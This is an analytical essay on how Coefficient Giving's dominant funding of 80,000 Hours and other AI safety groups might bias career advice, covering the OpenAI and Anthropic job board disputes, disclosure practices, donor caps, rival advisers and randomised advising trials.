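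All of this concerns philanthropy, which is only part of the money for AI safety. Government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, according to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, though Coefficient's growth since then may have reversed that. Companies also spend their own money on safety research. Coefficient's share of all AI safety funding is therefore smaller than its share of donations, but nobody has a good estimate of the overall share.

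### New donors

Coefficient changed its name partly because it wanted to work with more donors. It directed over $1 billion across all causes in 2025, according to *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026). Over $200 million of that came from donors other than Good Ventures, more than twice as much as the year before. Total giving rose by over 50%, so the outside donors' share grew from perhaps 15% to about 20%.

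Good Ventures therefore still provided around four-fifths of the money. Berger did not say how much of the outside money went to AI safety. Some of it may have gone to causes such as lead poisoning, for which Coefficient has organised a fund with other donors. He also wrote that Good Ventures was eager to give more, so its share could stay high even if other donors do too.

Coefficient can't always protect the organisations it supports if Good Ventures changes its mind about what to fund. In its guide for future grantmakers, 80,000 Hours warns that donors may overrule them, as when Good Ventures stopped funding some of the areas Coefficient worked on. An organisation in one of those areas could have lost its grant even if Coefficient's staff were completely satisfied with it.

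A much larger change could come from people who have made money from AI. Anthropic's co-founders have promised to give away four-fifths of their wealth, and the OpenAI Foundation has hundreds of billions of dollars, according to 80,000 Hours' guide. The guide cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could give $37 billion to $100 billion a year to all causes once the companies go public. If 1% of that went to AI safety, it would be $370 million to $1 billion a year, and the upper figure would match what Coefficient plans to spend in 2026.

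Nobody knows how much these donors will give to AI safety, or when. They would also create a new kind of dependence, since the value of their donations would rise and fall with the value of companies that AI safety organisations are supposed to scrutinise.

New donors may not bring new decision-makers, either. Coefficient's grantmakers told 80,000 Hours that a staff shortage limits how much they can give, and other large funders said the same. Newly rich people who want to fund AI safety will probably turn to one of the few organisations that already know the field. Coefficient is preparing for this. According to Manifund, a charitable funding platform, it announced on 30 October 2026 that Joe Huston would oversee the growth of its advisory work for major philanthropists. If many new donors follow its recommendations, the same people will still decide where much of the money goes.

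## Does the shared funder bias the advice?

80,000 Hours gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, so it has a reason to keep Coefficient happy. It is much harder to tell whether this changes the advice, because nobody can observe a version of 80,000 Hours funded by many small donations. But we can work out the ways the money might affect the advice and look for evidence of each.

### Four routes

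The crudest way a grantmaker could bias the advice is by telling the adviser to promote one employer or drop another. Instructions and suggestions from a funder can be benign. The think tank IAPS, for example, welcomed its grantmaker's suggestion of a fellowship. But readers of career advice have a right to know if a funder chose some of it.

People who depend on a grant may also hold back for fear of displeasing the funder, even if no one asks them to. In its guide to grantmaking careers, 80,000 Hours warns that applicants may "bend over backwards" to please a grantmaker who doesn't feel strongly about the matter. It tells grantmakers to speak carefully, in case someone mistakes a passing thought for a condition of funding. The warning is about grant applicants in general, a group that includes 80,000 Hours.

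A funder can bias the advice without pressuring anyone, by choosing which groups to support. Suppose ten groups want to offer career advice, and five of them think AI safety is the best field to enter. A funder with the same view supports those five, and the others give up for lack of money. The share of advisers recommending AI safety rises from half to all, although every remaining adviser is honest and nobody has changed their mind.

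Finally, a funder could bias the advice through how it measures success. It may judge the advice by counting how many people moved into valuable jobs. If the funder also decides which jobs are valuable, it will probably give high ratings to jobs at the organisations it supports, since it wouldn't support them otherwise. An adviser who tries to score well will then send people to those organisations. Tying later money to earlier results, as Open Philanthropy's first grant to 80,000 Hours did, is normal, but it makes the definition of a good result very important.

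| Route | Evidence that would show it | Can it work without bad faith? |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Emails, grant terms or testimony from former staff | Yes, if readers know about it |
| Anticipation | Drafts that staff softened or dropped, or advice that changes soon after the funder's preferences do | Yes, and staff may not notice they are doing it |
| Selection | A comparison of advisers the funder supported with those it turned down | Yes |
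| Measurement | Staff targets that give extra credit for jobs the funder values, and advisees whom those targets diverted from better options | Yes |

Most of this evidence would be in private files, but public dates count against the claim that Open Philanthropy paid 80,000 Hours to put AI first. 80,000 Hours has ranked AI as the top problem since 2016, and the first grant on Open Philanthropy's list came in 2017. Hope of a grant could in theory have influenced the ranking, but the order of events is easier to explain if Open Philanthropy chose to fund an organisation that already shared its view, or if both organisations read the same arguments and found them convincing.

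### OpenAI on the job board

In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit. As part of the arrangement, Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. A critic might therefore expect an adviser that Open Philanthropy also funds to be lenient towards OpenAI.

In early 2024 a forum writer complained, in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, that 80,000 Hours was handpicking jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic, some of which looked more like lobbying or engineering support than safety work. The writer had emailed staff about this about nine months earlier and thought applicants deserved a warning about the companies' role in the race to build more powerful AI.

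80,000 Hours replied that its policy was not to list jobs advancing AI capabilities at the leading companies. It removed one listing, for a prompt engineer. Links to its article on the arguments for and against working at an AI company had accidentally dropped off the listings, and it restored them.

Then OpenAI lost much of its safety staff. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight people known for their safety concerns who had recently left. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team working on how to control far more capable systems, said that safety had come second to products. His team had struggled to get computing power, although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's total. OpenAI then closed the team and moved its work into other groups.

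That summer a writer called Raemon asked for a bigger change in *80,000 Hours should remove OpenAI from the job board*. Raemon thought OpenAI had been manipulative and reckless, and that effective altruists should stop giving it free help with recruitment. The post accepted that a few individuals might still do good there, but said they would need to resist pressure from colleagues and distinguish research that prevents catastrophe from research that mostly improves products. Raemon didn't think a job board could prepare people for that, but was happy for 80,000 Hours to keep publishing longer articles about the choice.

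The job board's manager had also lost confidence that OpenAI would put safety first, but still thought some of the jobs were worth taking. The manager said the board was there to help people find useful work, and that listing a job did not mean endorsing the employer. A security engineer could do good at OpenAI even if the company were reckless, the manager argued, because the world would be better off if competitors couldn't steal its models. 80,000 Hours had already cut its OpenAI listings to information security and direct safety work, a small share of the jobs the company advertised.

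About a month later, 80,000 Hours revised the text on its OpenAI listings and added a link to concerns about the company's treatment of staff. OpenAI had threatened to take back shares that employees had already earned unless they agreed not to criticise it. Raemon called the revision an improvement. The earlier critic was less impressed, and pointed out that 80,000 Hours had tightened the listings only after the safety team collapsed, three years after the first wave of safety researchers left.

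The two sides mainly disagreed about how people use a job board. One organiser of AI safety groups said readers treat a listing as a recommendation, whatever the staff intend, and threatened to stop sending people to 80,000 Hours unless it added warnings. Another critic asked who would benefit from the safety listings, since anyone qualified for such a job presumably knew OpenAI existed. A commenter more sympathetic to 80,000 Hours conceded this, but thought the listings did little harm for the same reason.

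Someone also argued that OpenAI would fill the jobs anyway, so it was better for people who cared about safety to have them. Raemon answered that the departures were evidence against this, because people who cared about safety had already worked there and concluded that they couldn't change much.

It is hard to see the funder's influence here. By 2024 Open Philanthropy probably had little wish to protect OpenAI. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind the forum LessWrong, is one of Open Philanthropy's harshest critics. He thought Open Philanthropy's relations with OpenAI had broken down after OpenAI's board failed to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and that the funder no longer minded people criticising the company. If he is right, fear of the funder can't explain why 80,000 Hours kept the remaining listings.

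A shared theory is a better explanation. Open Philanthropy made its 2017 grant partly in the hope that people who worried about AI could improve OpenAI from inside, and the job board listed roles there on the same theory. The two organisations could make the same mistake without either one telling the other what to do.

### Karnofsky and Anthropic

The funder's ties to Anthropic are closer and more personal. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and has disclosed on his blog, *Cold Takes*, both the marriage and a financial interest in the company through her. When Open Philanthropy published its reasons for the 2017 OpenAI grant, it disclosed that the two were engaged and that Karnofsky shared a house with her brother Dario, who then worked at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic. Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy in 2024 and joined Anthropic in January 2025, as Fortune reported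 the following month.

There were other links to Anthropic. Dustin Moskovitz invested in its first large funding round in 2021, though he and Cari Tuna have pledged to give away most of their fortune. Luke Muehlhauser, now a managing director at Coefficient, has sat on Anthropic's board.

Karnofsky's marriage is more relevant to the charge of bias than his new job. For about three years after Anthropic was founded, he was one of the leaders of 80,000 Hours' main funder and had a family interest in Anthropic, while 80,000 Hours was sending people to work there. He now works for Anthropic instead of the funder, so the conflict is less direct, although his former colleagues presumably still know and respect him.

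In the 2024 dispute, the earlier complainant said that 80,000 Hours still listed 33 jobs at Anthropic after cutting back its OpenAI listings. One would expect this either from an adviser reluctant to offend its funder's friends or from one that had seen safety researchers leave OpenAI in large numbers and nothing similar at Anthropic. Raemon, who wanted both companies removed, thought the case against Anthropic was less clear.

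Google DeepMind would make a better comparison, because it also employs safety researchers but doesn't have these family ties to the funder. Someone could collect the safety jobs that Anthropic and DeepMind advertised over a year, ask outsiders to rate them without knowing the employer, and check whether 80,000 Hours listed more of Anthropic's jobs than of DeepMind's at the same rating. The figure of 33 alone can't show whether it did. In 2024 the listings for OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic all linked to the same cautionary article, which is a small sign of equal treatment.

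### Good Ventures withdraws from some areas

The best evidence that grantees worry about displeasing the funder comes from a dispute that had little to do with career advice. In 2024 Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, announced that Good Ventures would stop funding a handful of areas that made up less than 5% of its yearly grants. By default, it also wouldn't enter new areas in the near term. Berger apologised to the affected organisations and called heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk.

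Berger gave one example of work that Good Ventures would not fund: research on "digital minds", or whether AI systems could have interests that matter morally. A commenter who knew the animal welfare side said Good Ventures also would not fund work on wild animals or on invertebrates such as farmed shrimp.

Habryka said the announcement was misleading. He believed that Good Ventures had in effect blacklisted some groups for their associations, so that they couldn't get funding even for work it valued. If a funder merely leaves an area, an organisation can still get money for its work in other areas. In his view, Open Philanthropy also avoided grantees who might say something strange or controversial, and any policy work that leaned to the right. He wrote that it would never state such rules, and that people who failed to infer them would get less money.

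His own organisation had lost funding, so he wasn't a neutral observer. He also warned that he was speculating about motives and was more likely than usual to be wrong. But he knew many of the people involved, and he told Moskovitz that the decisions had made grantees more cautious.

Moskovitz replied that money was no longer the only thing in short supply, and that every cause also brought him stress and used up his attention, energy and political influence. He wanted to save these for work he believed in and hoped other donors would fund the rest. He objected when people reduced his reasons to public relations. He denied any history of lying and offered to leave Open Philanthropy's board if that would help it attract more donors.

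He largely accepted Habryka's account of caution among grantees, writing that "there is empirically a chilling effect from my decisions". He said he hadn't intended this and would try to reduce it. Donors rarely concede such a thing in public, but he was trusting a critic's reading of how people felt and had not investigated the matter himself.

By October 2025, Good Ventures had partly changed course and was open to funding work on digital minds and a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy. The wider range partly supports Habryka's claim about politics, because it implies that the range was narrower before.

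Another participant in these arguments accused Open Philanthropy of something closer to direct instruction. This person said it had tried to stop several people from explaining the dangers of AI to policymakers, on the grounds that they were too inexperienced. The participant named no one, and the accusation concerned political advocacy. The participant also thought that the problem had eased and that some of the interventions may have prevented real harm.

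None of these accounts mentions 80,000 Hours softening its advice. Its staff have the same incentive as other grantees, and at least some of them have probably thought about it. But people respond to incentives to very different degrees, and an organisation with more than a year's spending in reserve can risk annoying its funder more easily than one that needs the next grant to pay salaries.

Funding decisions like these can also affect career advice without influencing advisers. If Good Ventures declines to fund right-of-centre think tanks and nobody else funds them, those think tanks will have few jobs to advertise. A job board that lists every good opening in AI policy will then lean to the left, however independent its staff are. The cause would be which employers exist, though a reader might see it as bias in the board.

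### What disclosure covers

80,000 Hours generally tells readers about the conflict, which suggests it isn't trying to hide its funder's influence. Its grantmaking guide opens by saying that Coefficient is 80,000 Hours' primary funder, that the guide includes interviews with Coefficient's staff, and that the writer used to work there. Rodriguez made a similar disclosure in her podcast appeal.

The guide is also the clearest published example of how a funder's needs can become career advice. 80,000 Hours says it wrote the guide because several funders were worried about finding enough grantmakers. The guide recommends grantmaking as possibly the best way for a suitable person to have an impact. To show that one more grantmaker would make a difference, it quotes Muehlhauser, who says a new one at Coefficient would probably move over $30 million in the first year, much of which would otherwise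 sit in an account.

This could all be true, and a funder knows better than anyone whether it is short of staff. But almost all the named people the guide quotes are current or former grantmakers, and people tend to think their own work matters. A researcher who lost a grant, or someone who thinks the field should rely less on large foundations, might have given a different view of what another grantmaker adds.

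One of the guide's footnotes relies even more heavily on the funder's judgement. The guide says that Coefficient aims for grants that do over 2,000 times as much good per dollar as giving the money to someone who earns $50,000 a year. The footnote explains that Coefficient uses this standard only for global health and wellbeing, but says it is reasonable to assume that Coefficient considers its AI safety grants about as good, since otherwise it wouldn't make them. That may accurately describe what Coefficient believes, but it gives the reader no independent reason to think the grants are that good.

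To its credit, the guide also covers the drawbacks. It mentions Good Ventures' withdrawal and reports that some grantmakers regret grants they now think were mistaken or harmful. These are real criticisms of the profession, but the only one it ties to 80,000 Hours' own funder is brief and neutral in tone.

People also move between the two organisations. Alex Lawsen, who used to manage 80,000 Hours' advisers, is now a senior program officer at Coefficient, while the guide's writer moved from Coefficient to 80,000 Hours. Such moves are normal in a small field, and someone who has worked at both organisations will understand both jobs better. But the moves also make the organisations more likely to share assumptions, and an adviser who might want a job at Coefficient has a personal reason to stay on good terms with it.

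Habryka says METR and the Alignment Research Center took conflicts of interest seriously enough to mostly avoid Open Philanthropy's funding. But they then took a large share of the money available from other donors, which left less for everyone else who wanted independence.

### Criticising companies and criticising the funder

In late 2026, 80,000 Hours was willing to criticize AI companies. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin attacked Anthropic for privately promoting a draft federal law that would have made it very hard to stop a dangerous AI project. Only the Commerce Secretary could have requested a halt, only one court in Washington could have ordered it, and each order would have expired after 45 days. The draft would also have barred US states from requiring companies to publish safety plans or report incidents.

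Wiblin understood why Anthropic didn't want to give more power to an administration hostile to it, but he still called the bill "really wrong-headed" and urged Anthropic's employees to speak up against it. Zvi Mowshowitz had also criticised the draft in *AI #191*, and thought Anthropic's first attempts to explain it made matters worse.

The same episode criticised OpenAI for firing three safety researchers. Wiblin thought the reasons OpenAI gave, as the researchers reported them, were weak and probably a pretext. OpenAI denied this. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the company said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information and that it remained committed to working with outside evaluators.

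These criticisms are good evidence that 80,000 Hours is willing to offend employers it sends people to, but much weaker evidence that it would offend its funder, because Coefficient may well have agreed with them. Coefficient funds AI safety work because it thinks AI companies could cause a catastrophe, so it has no obvious reason to punish an adviser for telling those companies to be more careful.

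Anthropic is a partial exception, given the personal ties. If staff at 80,000 Hours thought that any attack on Anthropic would endanger their grant, Wiblin would probably have said less. But Habryka thought the unwritten rules made it safe to mix praise with criticism of Anthropic, and risky to say the company was harmful and should stop. Wiblin criticised one bill and acknowledged that many people at AI companies want to do the right thing, so even this episode doesn't test the limit Habryka described.

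The episode is only weak evidence that 80,000 Hours is independent, as a example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an independent adviser would have criticised Anthropic's bill nine times out of ten, and an adviser afraid of its funder eight times out of ten. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that 80,000 Hours was independent should raise that to only 53% after hearing the episode.

Silence about the funder is weak evidence too. Between 24 September and 30 November 2026, 80,000 Hours published a dozen posts on Substack, several of them critical of AI companies, and no title mentions Coefficient. Most organisations rarely attack their donors in headlines, and commentators had much more to write about AI companies in those months. Suppose an independent adviser had a 10% chance of criticising its funder in a headline during that period, and one afraid of its funder had a 1% chance.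 Silence would then lower the probability of independence from 50% to about 48%.

A better test would be a case where 80,000 Hours and its funder wanted different things. The moral status of digital minds might be one. Good Ventures declined to fund the subject in 2024, but had become willing to by August 2026, when 80,000 Hours listed it among its "emerging priorities". If 80,000 Hours promoted the subject while Good Ventures was still refusing to pay for it, that would show some independence, but the 2026 list doesn't settle whether it did.

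Another possible example is a change to 80,000 Hours' job board in July 2026. *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026) announced that the board would stop listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. It would still list junior jobs in those areas and link to other boards for the rest. The article explained that AI had improved faster that year than the writer expected, so work on AI now seemed far more valuable by comparison.

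More than half of the money Coefficient has given away went to causes other than AI safety, including global health and farm animal welfare. An adviser trying to please all of Coefficient would have kept recruiting for those causes, so the decision counts against the idea that 80,000 Hours simply promotes whatever its funder pays for. But Coefficient supports 80,000 Hours from its budget for global catastrophic risks, and the grantmakers who run that budget had little reason to object to the decision.

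## What could be changed, and at what cost?

80,000 Hours already tells readers that Coefficient Giving is its largest funder. It could also label each employer on its job board that Coefficient funds. This would take very little work and would answer the complaint about undisclosed conflicts of interest. It would be worth doing even if the funding has never influenced the advice.

### Conflict notices

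Other organisations in the field already publish notices of this kind. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* names Coefficient as the publication's primary funder. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, gives more detail. Its *Our funding* lists every donation of $70,000 or more with its date and amount, including $22.7 million from Coefficient in October 2026. METR's *Holden Karnofsky*, a short profile of a former unpaid adviser, discloses his ties to Anthropic and OpenAI in one sentence.

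Epoch did not reveal until 20 December 2024 that OpenAI had supported the creation of FrontierMath, Epoch's test of mathematical ability, and some people in AI accused Epoch of impropriety, according to *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI* (2025).

A notice on the job board might read "Coefficient Giving, our largest funder, has given this organisation $2 million since 2023". If the board covered 500 employers and each took ten minutes to check, the first round would take about 83 hours. Staff would also have to ask employers about grants that Coefficient doesn't publish. The notice wouldn't remove the conflict of interest, and readers would still have to guess how much it matters.

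### Turning money down

METR, which tests advanced AI models, says it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of the leading ones. It accepts free use of the companies' models, which it discloses. The rule on employee donations seems to have become stricter. In an undated fundraising post, Elizabeth Barnes of METR had written that it was open to gifts from individual employees if they weren't senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding.

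Habryka's claim that METR mostly avoided money from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) is harder to confirm. METR's statement doesn't rule out taking that money. METR doesn't name Coefficient among its supporters, which fits his account, but it says it has many others.

METR can be selective because it has attracted unusually varied donors, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and people from the trading firm Jane Street. But Barnes wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR has to compete with AI companies for staff and that fundraising limits its hiring to some degree. METR also still draws on the same circle of people, despite its separate funding. Ajeya Cotra, who once checked 80,000 Hours' claims of impact for Open Philanthropy, is now on METR's technical staff.

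80,000 Hours would face a harder choice if it wanted to rely less on Coefficient. Some of the most promising new donors made their money at AI companies, and 80,000 Hours sends people to work at those companies. An adviser that replaced Coefficient's grants with gifts from Anthropic's employees would be recommending jobs at its donors' employer. METR's earlier rule, which limited the total and excluded money from senior staff, might be a reasonable compromise. An adviser that refused both sources would probably have to be much smaller.

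### Capping one donor's share

Cremer's *EA Structural Reforms*, a list she first circulated among funders, proposes that every effective-altruist institution cut its reliance on the movement's funders by 50% within five years. Organisations would then have to convince outsiders that their work was good.

80,000 Hours gets about 70% of its income from Coefficient, so halving that share would bring it to 35%. The next table applies various caps on Coefficient's share to 80,000 Hours' 2025 budget of $10.4 million, assuming it would still receive about $4 million a year from everyone else, as it did in 2023 and 2024.

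| Cap on Coefficient's share | Budget if others still give $4 million | Needed from others to keep the 2025 budget |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $8.0 million | $5.2 million |
| 35% | $6.2 million | $6.8 million |
| 20% | $5.0 million | $8.3 million |

Cremer's target would therefore require 80,000 Hours to either raise 70% more from other donors or shrink by two-fifths. Her proposal was stricter than the version in the table because it covered all the movement's funders, not just the biggest. Open Philanthropy tried a milder version when it capped its early grants to 80,000 Hours at the amount other donors gave, but it soon dropped the rule.

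A cap would hurt small organisations more than large ones. High Impact Professionals had the equivalent of 1.6 full-time staff in 2025, so if it hired a full-time fundraiser, that person would make up more than a third of the team. Several small advisers could share a fundraiser, but they would then be approaching the same donors together.

Reserves and longer grants have smaller drawbacks. 80,000 Hours already has enough savings to last about 18 months, but reserves sit unused until they are needed, and people who expect AGI by 2030 have reason to want the money spent soon. Most of these savings presumably came from Coefficient anyway.

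A multi-year grant without conditions on the content of the advice would make staff less anxious about displeasing the funder, at least until renewal approached. The funder could also promise to pay for a further year if it decided to leave. The drawback is that the funder would give up some of its power to stop paying for work that had gone wrong, and a dissatisfied funder is one of the few outsiders who can force an adviser to change.

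### Sharing the decisions

Cremer also proposed that the movement make funding decisions collectively within five years. It would begin with small pots of money in a low-risk cause and compare several procedures, in which participants would weigh the arguments in public and then vote. Subject experts would always take part. Meanwhile, randomly chosen groups of effective altruists would review the decisions of an existing funding committee.

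Her list included legal and financial support for whistleblowers, published funding sources, and detailed reporting of conflicts of interest in grantmaking. She was less certain about a "counter foundation" that would pay for investigative journalism and research critical of the movement, and whose minimum budget would be proportional to other funding. If the minimum were 1% of the $1 billion Coefficient plans to spend on AI safety in 2026, the foundation would get $10 million, nearly as much as 80,000 Hours' yearly budget.

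*Doing EA Better* adopted many of these ideas. It also proposed letting employees decide the strategy of their own organisations and having randomly selected assemblies consider questions that affect the whole movement. It complained that leaders had rejected even small experiments and given little explanation. After FTX collapsed, *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023) likewise called for a humbler and more decentralised movement.

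Some readers thought the proposals conflicted. One objected that an organisation would stop being effective-altruist if it hired many people from outside effective altruism and then let its staff run it. Another thought a formal whistleblowing scheme made little sense for a team of four, and that a scheme existing only on paper could be worse than none. *Moving Toward More Concrete Proposals for Reform* (Jason, 2023) argues that discussions of reform had often been unhelpful because they lacked specifics, and suggests raising a modest sum to pay people to develop the proposals.

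Wise (2023), in *Project on organizational reforms in EA*, described a project she ran from CEA's community health team with Ozzie Gooen of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute and Sam Donald of Open Philanthropy, with advice from about a dozen other people. Their ideas included fundraising training to help organisations find more donors, shared operations support, and a project to watch for risks affecting several organisations at once. These are sensible, but they would mostly help organisations run better and would take little power from Open Philanthropy, the main funder and Donald's employer.

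The movement has made some of the easier changes. For example, 80,000 Hours publishes a list of donors and has its own boards. But Coefficient's staff still recommend the grants that pay for most of 80,000 Hours' work.

The money belongs to Tuna and Moskovitz, so collective decisions would bind them only if they agreed. They might reasonably agree to a trial with a small sum. Even then, a random sample of effective altruists would probably share many of the grantmakers' assumptions. Voting would make grantees less dependent on a few individuals, but it would bring in new ideas only if people from outside the movement could also vote, which Cremer's plan allowed.

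### Advisers with other starting points

People who dislike 80,000 Hours' priorities can already get advice elsewhere. Probably Good, launched in 2020, advises people at all career stages, covers a range of causes and bases its guidance on each person's own values. In *Scaling our one-on-one career advising* (2025), Probably Good said it had roughly doubled its advising capacity since restarting its calls earlier that year.

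Probably Good is growing quickly from a small base. In *We grew ~10x last year*, it reported helping more than 85 people move into impactful careers over about a year and a half, 17 times as many as in its previous evaluation period. The earlier figure was therefore about five. A reader asked how it tells these moves apart from ones that would have happened anyway. The same doubt applies to 80,000 Hours' figures.

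Probably Good is not independent of the main funder. It had received $300,000 from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) by July 2022, according to the EA Forum's page *Probably Good*, and in late 2024 it received what it calls "an ambitious grant" from the same funder to expand. Coefficient Giving describes a user, Miri, who found Probably Good's information unbiased and trustworthy. It helped her decide to apply to the Charity Entrepreneurship programme, which another Coefficient grantee runs, and she went on to co-found a nonprofit that works on access to contraceptives. This seems to have turned out well, but one funder was again paying both the adviser and the organisation that ran the advisee's next programme.

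Animal Advocacy Careers, which starts from concern for animals, filled 105 roles at leading animal advocacy organisations in five years. Its advising calls alone produce fewer results. In a comment on *Why you should apply for career advising*, a staff member knew of only eight career changes from the previous year's calls, though some were very valuable.

The School for Moral Ambition, which Jan-Willem van Putten co-founded, tries to make this kind of career mainstream. In the Existential Hope podcast episode *How to build a career that actually changes the world*, he discussed leaving a prestigious job, getting used to a lower standard of living, and finding support from others doing the same. The School might reach lawyers and consultants who would never visit the EA Forum, but recruiting people from prestigious careers hardly answers the charge of elitism. The episode's reading list also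 included 80,000 Hours, for its method of comparing problems. Judging whether the School is a real alternative would require knowing how many people it has moved, where they went and who paid for it.

None of these organisations fills the most obvious gap. Someone who already wants to work on AI safety needs an adviser who takes the risk seriously but disagrees with 80,000 Hours about which research and policies would reduce it, not one who tells them that animals matter too.

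### Rival agendas and stricter evidence

80,000 Hours could supply some of this disagreement itself. For each major research agenda, it could publish the best case for the agenda and a reply by its strongest critic. It could also list the assumptions the agenda depends on, the results that would lead supporters to abandon it, and roughly how many people work on it. Readers could then see when two agendas rest on the same assumption, and advisers could tell when an agenda had become crowded.

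Cremer suggested something similar for the movement's conferences. She wanted to replace admiring interviews of leaders with debates between well-known people about their disagreements, and to have outside academics give central talks.

Paying two writers $2,000 each per agenda would cost $40,000 for ten agendas, or about 0.4% of 80,000 Hours' 2025 budget. The larger drawback would be that newcomers would find a balanced page harder to use than a ranking, and some would put off deciding or follow the more famous writer.

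Where researchers share a mistake, better evidence would help more than better debate. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, by Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University, sets out eight principles for making safety claims easier to check. Researchers would disclose their funding and conflicts of interest, publish failures as well as successes, and reveal any access to models that an outsider repeating the work wouldn't have. Independent teams would try to find flaws in important results.

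The requirements would be stricter when the stakes were higher. Someone exploring an early idea would only have to label speculation, list the main uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest. A claim that a method reduces the risk of catastrophe would need an independent replication or a hostile test by outsiders, and evidence used to justify releasing a system would have to meet all eight principles. Researchers could keep dangerous details private, but a committee with outside members would have to record why.

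In a pilot, Navaie checked ten AI safety papers and found that nine discussed their limitations but none cited an independent check of its central claim. Ten papers are too few to describe a field, and only one person coded them. Still, if 30% of papers cited such a check, a random sample of ten would have less than a 3% chance of including none that did.

Nobody has yet tested whether the code improves research. Navaie expects the first adopters to be at a disadvantage, since replication takes time that competitors can spend on new papers. Funders could remove this disadvantage by paying for checks and requiring them from everyone. But because so many researchers depend on Coefficient's funding, a requirement from Coefficient would spread quickly and could make their methods more alike. Funders could reduce that risk by requiring an independent check of the result without prescribing the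 method.

### A lottery for advising calls

80,000 Hours could allocate some of its advising calls by lottery among applicants who meet a basic standard. This would measure what the calls achieve and prevent reviewers from favoring applicants from famous universities over others who also meet the standard.

Animal Advocacy Careers' *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions* describes two preregistered randomised trials, one of hour-long advising calls and one of a nine-week online course. The organisation took the results as tentative evidence that both services helped, but methodological difficulties kept the results from being conclusive.

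In its 2020 review, Animal Advocacy Careers said that half of the applicants to one service in its trials had received nothing, which had held down the number of participants, and that it wouldn't do this again. This objection is weaker for 80,000 Hours, which already turns most applicants away, so a lottery would change who gets a call without reducing the number of calls.

Choosing at random among qualified applicants would lose something only if reviewers can tell which of them would benefit most. In the invented example of 1,000 applicants, choosing at random among those who passed a work test missed only one outstanding person whom a preference for elite graduates would have reached. When reviewers find applicants hard to tell apart, the loss should be close to zero.

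Measuring the effect of a call would take years. Suppose 10% of qualified applicants move into AI safety within two years without a call, and 15% do so with one. Under standard assumptions, a trial would need about 680 people in each group to detect this difference. At 200 lottery calls a year, recruitment would take almost three and a half years, and by then the advice and the job market might both have changed.

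Some losers would also get advice elsewhere. Probably Good tells people unsure which service to use to apply to both. If a quarter of the losers got equally useful advice from someone else, the trial would need almost 1,300 people in each group.

A commenter on Probably Good's launch suggested assigning suitable applicants at random to one organisation or the other. This would be kinder, since everyone would get a call, and it would test whether the choice of adviser affects what people go on to do. Another commenter warned that the two organisations hope for different outcomes and that many applicants would end up using both. But a critic worried about homogeneity would learn a lot from even a crude comparison of the careers each group chose.

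### Tests, pay and places

Employers in AI safety already use work tests, so applicants wouldn't find them strange. In interviews with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and the people hiring them, one organisation said candidates with impressive CVs had done surprisingly badly in its trials, while someone with a less obvious background had excelled. But one applicant for a job managing a small team went through eight stages over eight months, including two tests that took eight hours in total.

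Hiring tests need to be short at first, and employers should pay applicants for longer ones, since unpaid tests favour people with time to spare. One employer had 670 applicants for a single post. Paying all of them $25 an hour for a two-hour test would cost $33,500. If the employer used a ten-minute exercise to choose 60 people for the longer test, the cost would fall to $3,000, but the exercise might screen out some good candidates.

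Pay matters even more for training. The Generator Residency, for example, offers three paid months in Berkeley to people who want non-research jobs in AI safety. The pay helps people without savings, though someone in Lagos or Jakarta may still have trouble getting a visa.

It is easier to provide advice than jobs for people outside the United States and Britain. Organisers of local effective-altruism groups around the world already hold calls much like those of 80,000 Hours. They may know local ministries and universities better, but they also have ties to the movement, so they help it reach more people but do less to broaden its views. 80,000 Hours could pay some of them for their time and label vacancies that allow remote work or offer help with visas. Advice in other languages would need people who know the countries where it will be used, since a translated guide to jobs in Washington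 is of little use in Jakarta.

Every route into the field eventually needs mentors. If a three-month stipend costs $15,000 ($5,000 a month), the $2 million a year that 80,000 Hours cut from its marketing would pay for about 133 places. At the ratio of mentors to fellows that MATS planned for summer 2026, they would need about 110 more mentors, many of whom would have to take time from the research that the field is short of.

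Those 133 people would then need jobs. Coefficient could fund the stipends, the mentors and many of the jobs, probably faster than any other funder. The field would have a broader intake but depend even more on Coefficient.
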